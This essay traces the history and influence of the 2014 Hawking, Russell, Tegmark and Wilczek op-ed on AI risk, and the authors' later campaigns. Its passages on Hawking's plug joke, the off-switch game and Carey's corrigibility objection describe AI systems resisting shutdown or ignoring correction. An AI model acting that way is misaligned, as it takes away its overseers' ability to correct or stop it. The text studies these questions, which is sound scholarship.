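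Leonard had a point about the examples, which were not the best evidence available, but his broader judgement has not held up well. He described the recent advances as pattern matching that relied on large amounts of data and processing power, as though that ruled out anything more. Deep learning also works this way, and it led to the systems that now prove theorems.

Electronic Design's columnist gave him a better answer than the op-ed had. The columnist wrote that even if machines never become self-aware, engineers could give a complex system a high-level motive, such as maximising the return on an investment, and get unpredictable and harmful results. This is almost the argument about badly specified goals that the op-ed had left out. The columnist also suggested that self-awareness might emerge from a large enough network of logic gates, much as a traffic jam emerges from cars and roads.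 This point is weaker because nobody knows whether size is enough, and a machine with the wrong goal could do damage without being aware of anything.

### The broadcasts of 9 May

Two American radio programmes took up the subject on Friday 9 May. One was *To the Point*, a current-affairs show on the California station KCRW. In *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, the presenter, Olney (2014), introduced *Transcendence* as the latest film about AI acting against its creators, and told listeners that Hawking thought it was "already time to get serious about science fiction made real". The 51-minute episode also covered Vladimir Putin's visit to Crimea and a loss of confidence in America's leaders. The programme notes don't list any guests.

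The other programme, Science Friday, had Russell as a guest. In *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), a 27-minute discussion, he and Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, reviewed the film as scientists. The World published a written account, *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines*, on 19 May. It doesn't mention the op-ed, but Russell repeated the line about AI being history's biggest event and perhaps its last, and added that people working in such a field had better take responsibility.

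Russell and Koch both thought the central plot device of *Transcendence* was absurd. Caster's colleagues copy his mind with what Russell estimated were about twenty-five electrodes. Koch explained that nobody knows how detailed such a copy would have to be. Memories are stored in the brain's roughly one quadrillion connections between nerve cells. He said scientists could not yet accurately simulate a worm with only 302 nerve cells.

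They still took the danger seriously. Russell compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists who discovered the chain reaction and then realised that they needed a controlled one. The comparison explains the control problem better than anything in the op-ed, because reactors and bombs use the same physics but engineers can regulate the reaction only in a reactor. The comparison is imperfect because an AI, unlike uranium, might resist control. Koch thought AI might prove to be humanity's final invention within fifty to a hundred years, a longer timescale than the few decades in the op-ed's analogy of an alien arrival.

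Russell also said that senior people in AI who had never publicly shown concern were telling him privately that the issue needed attention. This was more hopeful than his account to GiveWell in February, when he described colleagues as defensive. The op-ed may have prompted some of them to approach him, but he didn't say so, and private conversations can't be checked.

The World's headline was about "conscious" machines, but Russell had told the programme that he knew of nobody in AI who was seriously trying to build one. He said that if somebody gave him a trillion dollars to build one, he would give it back, because nobody has any idea what consciousness is. He was worried about machines that are very capable and hard to control. Hawking wasn't involved in this broadcast, so his fame can't explain why the headline missed the point. Films about machines that become conscious had probably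 shaped what editors expected a scientist to fear.

### Satire and John Oliver

The satirical newspaper The Onion also ran an item about Hawking and AI, made up of invented reactions from members of the public. At least one reader at the time connected it to the op-ed, probably correctly, though The Onion could have been responding to the news reports.

John Oliver interviewed Hawking for his HBO comedy programme on 15 June. In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Oliver refers to "a recent op-ed column" and tells Hawking "you said" before reading out its lines that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He stops before the clause about learning to avoid the risks, then asks whether robots are going to destroy humanity. Hawking replies that AI could be a real danger in the not-too-distant future, because it could improve itself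 and outsmart everyone. The op-ed was vaguer about when this might happen.

Oliver asked why he couldn't just unplug a hostile robot. Hawking answered with an old joke in which scientists ask an intelligent computer whether there is a God. "There is now," it replies, and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn the computer off. Viewers could learn from the joke about a part of the control problem missing from both versions of the op-ed, that a sufficiently capable machine might prevent people from switching it off. The joke doesn't explain why a machine would do this.

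Hawking did not mention his co-authors in the interview, but it would be unfair to make much of that, because the interview was comic and each answer took him a long time to compose. The next day Salon (2014) called the article "Hawking's Op-Ed piece". The Daily Dot's headline for *Stephen Hawking tells John Oliver he's an idiot* also included the claim that robots "will destroy us". The same site had published Klee's complaint about exaggerated headlines six weeks earlier.

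### Studies of the coverage

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has studied the wider series of warnings that followed. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), Galanos compiled a chronology of press statements about AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and traced them into government policy papers in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the people who made the statements "expanding experts" because they had undoubted expertise in one field and spoke publicly about another. Galanos found that AI specialists were largely missing from the debate, and recommended bringing them into policymaking. A later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, singled out Hawking and Elon Musk as people with little or no knowledge of AI programming who influenced policy discussions in those years.

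Even if a chronology shows that officials repeated a warning after a celebrity gave it, they might have taken up the subject anyway, especially since AI was improving quickly over the same four years. A chronology also doesn't measure what ordinary readers believed.

The op-ed also complicates the claim that experts were absent, because Russell, who was as expert as anyone, co-wrote it. The headlines left him out, and Leonard's account didn't mention him at all. A researcher who works from press reports may therefore find fewer specialists than actually spoke, because journalists left some of them out. That would still support Galanos's complaint about the public debate, but it would shift some of the blame from the celebrities to editors.

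For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) studied the field's history and interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they sometimes exaggerated a little to win funding. Twenty-five volunteers from one country can't represent the whole profession, but these admissions suggest that outsiders weren't the only ones who inflated expectations.

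In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham describes searching the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that contained both "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Interest rose markedly from around 2017. She includes the op-ed in her history but gives no count of the articles about it.

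Her search would have missed some of the reports, because the phrase "existential risk" occurs in the op-ed only in the name of the Cambridge centre. A reporter who left out the list of institutes would usually have left out the phrase too. Of the seven reports in the table, those in Salon, TheBlaze and the Daily Dot don't contain it. Her figures therefore understate the 2014 coverage. They still suggest that the op-ed did not set off a lasting surge by itself, because the big increase came three years later, when AI had become much more capable. British newspapers had also written about the subject as early as 2012, when some tabloids nicknamed CSER the centre for Terminator studies.

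### Readership

Nobody seems to have published readership figures for either version of the op-ed. A place at the top of the Huffington Post's front page must have brought some readers, but the site changed that page often, and many visitors would have seen only the headline. Achenbach's remark about everyone's attention is an impression he formed more than a year later.

Counting the reports would not show how much attention the article received, because websites copied one another. Geeks Are Sexy took its quotations from io9, and TheBlaze credited another site for the story. A dozen articles could reflect the decisions of three or four editors. No known survey asked people in 2014 whether they had heard of the warning, who they thought had written it, or whether they thought the "worst mistake" was building AI or ignoring it.

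## How the authors repeated and changed the message after 2014

Hawking kept using sentences from the op-ed until he died in March 2018, which brought them to much larger audiences, though nobody knows how many people read the original in 2014. Russell and Tegmark also reused its phrases, but they gradually asked for more than research.

### Hawking's speeches and interviews

In December 2014 Hawking told an interviewer that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new speech system, which learned to suggest the words he might want next. He feared that a machine able to match people would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. This was bleaker than the op-ed, which had qualified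 its warning with "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

Hawking supplied the op-ed's missing argument in October 2015, while answering questions on Reddit. In answers reprinted by the World Economic Forum, he said that the real risk was competence, not malice. He gave the example of someone building a hydroelectric dam, who may flood an anthill without hating ants. He credited Omohundro with the point that a machine would want to survive and gain resources whatever its goal was. He probably took the ant example from Tegmark, whose Edge essay had used the same anthill and dam that January.

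A year later Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre led from Cambridge. His speech, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, repeated much of the op-ed with slight changes. In 2014 he and his co-authors had written that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history". He now said it "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation", and still warned that it could be the last. He recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!"

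In November 2017, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Hawking changed the line again. He said that creating AI successfully might prove to be the biggest event our civilisation has known, "Or the worst. We just don't know." *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) opened with these words. They suit a headline, but the contrast is muddled because the worst event in history would also be one of the biggest. They are also milder than the original warning that the event might be the last, since people could survive the worst event in their history but not the last one.

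The change is poor evidence of how Hawking's views developed, because parts of the speech closely match the BBC's 2014 report. Ingham (2018), who reported the speech for the magazine Factor, quotes Hawking as saying that we cannot know if AI will infinitely help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. The BBC had quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, saying almost exactly this, as an optimist who disagreed with Hawking. The speech also borrowed the BBC reporter's own sentence about clever machines that would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". Hawking wrote extremely slowly, so he had good reason to build speeches from existing text, and somebody else may have helped.

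### The endorsement and the last book

Hawking's endorsement of *Life 3.0*, which Penguin Random House prints on its page for the book, consists mainly of the op-ed's final sentence. It includes the phrases "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" and "what can we do now", which The Independent's editors removed, so Hawking or his office was working from the April version. Tegmark, who wrote the book, quite possibly also drafted the words Hawking used to endorse it.

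*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. His family and colleagues finished it using his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. Its chapter on AI reuses more of the op-ed than any of the speeches did. Sixteen of the twenty sentences in the April version reappear at least in part, five of them unchanged except for spelling and punctuation. Together, the sixteen make up about a sixth of the chapter. The "text message" from the aliens and the "small" institutes again come from the April version.

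| Subject | April 2014 | Book, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaty | The UN and Human Rights Watch "have advocated" one | The UN "is debating" one |
| The economy | "great wealth and great dislocation" | "great prosperity and equality" |
| What AI might help to end | War, disease and poverty | Disease and poverty |
| Today's achievements | Will "probably pale" beside later ones | Will "surely pale" beside later ones |
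| Lack of research | A present problem | A past problem, which "is now changing" |

The book corrects the op-ed's mistake about the UN. It also discloses that Hawking sat on FLI's advisory board, which the op-ed had not mentioned. But its phrase "prosperity and equality" reverses the op-ed's warning about the economy. In 2015 Hawking had said on Reddit that technology was driving "ever-increasing inequality", so the phrase is probably a misprint or an editor's misreading.

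Much of the rest of the chapter's argument comes from the Reddit answers, the BBC interview and FLI's open letter of January 2015. Hawking ends by comparing AI with fire, which people learned to handle by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher. Tegmark had already made that comparison in his Edge essay and in Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*. Much of the wording of the warning in the op-ed, the letter, *Life 3.0* and Hawking's last book came from one small group, perhaps mostly from Tegmark, though a reader who found it in all four might think that several eminent people had reached it separately.

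The chapter also lists Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak, the co-founders of Microsoft and Apple, among those who had echoed Hawking's concerns. Both had done so in 2015, but as The Washington Times (2018) pointed out that week, Gates had since said that people shouldn't panic about AI, and Wozniak had said that it didn't scare him at all. Wozniak later changed his mind again and signed FLI's call for a pause.

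### Russell's proposed method

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the op-ed "a review of *Transcendence*", though he almost certainly signed it before seeing the film. He was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask him about it. On his way home he stopped in Boston and took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema to see the film. He shrank into his seat when activists worried about superintelligence shot a Berkeley AI professor on screen. He writes that after the op-ed he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

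Russell kept the op-ed's phrase about the biggest event in history and used it to introduce a technical proposal. In 2021 the BBC chose him to give the Reith Lectures, its annual series by a leading thinker. He was the first computer scientist invited to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), a notice from his research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI gives the title of the first lecture as "The Biggest Event in Human History". The later lectures covered jobs, war and a new way of designing AI.

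In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell calls the existing approach to AI the "standard model", in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this approach will become untenable as machines enter the real world, because objectives are so hard to specify. He would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he describes this as an "assistance game", in which a machine has to act in a person's interests without knowing exactly what they are.

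*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, shows why uncertainty might make a machine accept correction. Suppose a household robot estimates that its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the family and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4 points, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot first lets the family decide, and they always judge correctly, they will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, which raises the expected value to 7 points. The robot therefore does better by leaving the family able to switch it off, though it would gain nothing from this if it were certain that its plan was good.

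If the family decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 7 − 10e points, so the robot should consult them only if they are wrong less than 30 per cent of the time. A machine much cleverer than its owners might reasonably conclude that they are wrong more often than that. Ryan Carey raised a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017): if engineers give the machine a mistaken picture of how human behaviour reflects human wishes, it may confidently ignore an order to shut down. Russell's method is an advance on the op-ed, which offered none, but it moves part of the difficulty from specifying what people want to specifying how a machine should learn it. AI companies have not built their leading models this way.

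Russell had the outline of this proposal early. In his slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he suggests that machines should learn human values by observation and explore cautiously. He also says that "the goal is not to stop AI research", and compares AI safety to containment in nuclear fusion, which physicists treat as part of their job. In the abstract for a Cambridge talk published by CSER, probably from 2015, he says the field needs "a fundamental reorientation".

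By 2026 Russell also wanted legal limits on AI. In June, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report, quoted his warning that humanity was losing control of AI. In October he commented on OpenAI's decision not to release a model, planned as GPT-6.1 Astra, over worries about its goals. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview with The Information, he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014 because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considers unattainable.

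In the same interview he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development. He would rather have governments certify every model before a company can sell it, as they do with airliners. Certification could be stricter than a slowdown, since companies might be unable to pass it. But a rule about sales would not have prevented that summer's attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were still being tested inside OpenAI.

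### From research to prohibition

FLI's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the op-ed's sentence about civilisation as a product of intelligence but left out the aliens, the singularity and the warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history. It asked for research on making AI do what people want. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark signed it, as did thousands of others, including several heads of AI laboratories and Peter Norvig, whose absence from the op-ed one early reader had regretted. The mild wording made the letter easy for them to sign but had little effect on the press coverage. Tegmark complained that within a day journalists were calling the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising.

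That July, the institute first asked for a limit on AI, in a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Scientific American counted 2,500 signers, including Hawking. The ban concerned one use of AI, and researchers could support it without slowing their own work.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, FLI published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. If the laboratories refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Russell and Tegmark both signed, but no leading company paused. Russell also discussed the letter on Science Friday, where he had reviewed *Transcendence* nine years earlier.

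Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared superintelligence to an asteroid instead of to aliens. He argued that people would try to deflect an asteroid but had met the threat of superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. He also wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it came from a 2022 survey that only about one in six of the researchers contacted had answered.

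In October 2025 FLI published its roughly thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Russell signed, but said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description seems milder than the word "prohibition". The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would enforce the prohibition on a country that ignored it.

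Tegmark still saw promise in the technology. He told the Guardian, in an interview quoted by MIT News, that controlled superintelligence could be "the greatest empowerment moment in human history". A ban also follows fairly naturally from the op-ed's reasoning. If the outcome depends on whether anyone can control such a machine, and nobody yet knows how, waiting is an obvious option. The authors didn't raise it in 2014, when superintelligence seemed decades away and there was likely to be enough time for research. By 2023 Tegmark and Russell no longer thought so.

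### Wilczek's later essays

Wilczek has been much less prominent in these campaigns, but in 2015 he wrote his own essay on AI for Edge, *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the mind emerges from matter, so human intelligence is already a kind of machine intelligence, which supports the op-ed's claim about physics. He also put more weight on weapons than the op-ed had. Machines do what their incentives lead them to do, he wrote, and armies would want theirs to be alert to threats and good at fighting them. If engineers got those values slightly wrong, they might produce clever, powerful and paranoid machines.

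Wilczek thought that autonomous weapons were the most plausible route to losing control of AI, because armies have a lot of money and feel obliged to compete. The op-ed had discussed both subjects without explaining how they were connected.

In *The Unity of Intelligence*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Wilczek compared brains with computers. He concluded that the computer's advantages, such as speed, look permanent, while the brain's, such as self-repair, look temporary. He expected engineers to need decades to catch up, which is compatible with the op-ed's "coming decades". Neither essay contradicts the op-ed, which he had proposed.

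### What the op-ed changed

The evidence doesn't support Scientific American's claim that Musk and Gates were responding to Tegmark. Shermer records in *Apocalypse A.I.* that Musk was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when he tweeted in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gates said in 2015 that he agreed with Musk. Hawking had worried about machines long before he knew of FLI. In 2001 he told the German magazine Focus that people might need genetic engineering to keep ahead of computers.

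Most of what followed in 2014 and 2015 would probably have happened without the op-ed. Bostrom's book was already forthcoming, and FLI's founders had agreed on their main goal and found their first donor before the op-ed existed. Their conference, the 2015 letter and Musk's grants all served that goal, and none clearly depended on the Huffington Post article. Huw Price, who led the Leverhulme centre where Hawking joked about being heard, had co-founded CSER two years before the op-ed.

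The evidence that the op-ed had some influence is strongest for its own authors. It gave Hawking sentences that he repeated to large audiences for the rest of his life. It also made Russell's position public, although he had already given his Dulwich talk and would probably have spoken up soon anyway. Hearing a serious AI researcher say these things in April 2014 may have made it easier for others to sign a letter nine months later, but this is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked the signers.

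The op-ed's effect on the general public is even harder to find. A Wall Street Journal reviewer, quoted by Penguin Random House, thought that the idea of superintelligence running amok had gained credence by 2017 "partly thanks to Mr. Tegmark". But publishers choose flattering reviews, and this one was about a book and several years of campaigning rather than the op-ed. Air Mail, a weekly online magazine, claims in a 2026 profile of Russell that hardly anyone listened to him until ChatGPT appeared. Some researchers and donors had in fact responded by 2015, but most other people began to take his warnings seriously only after they had used a capable AI system themselves.
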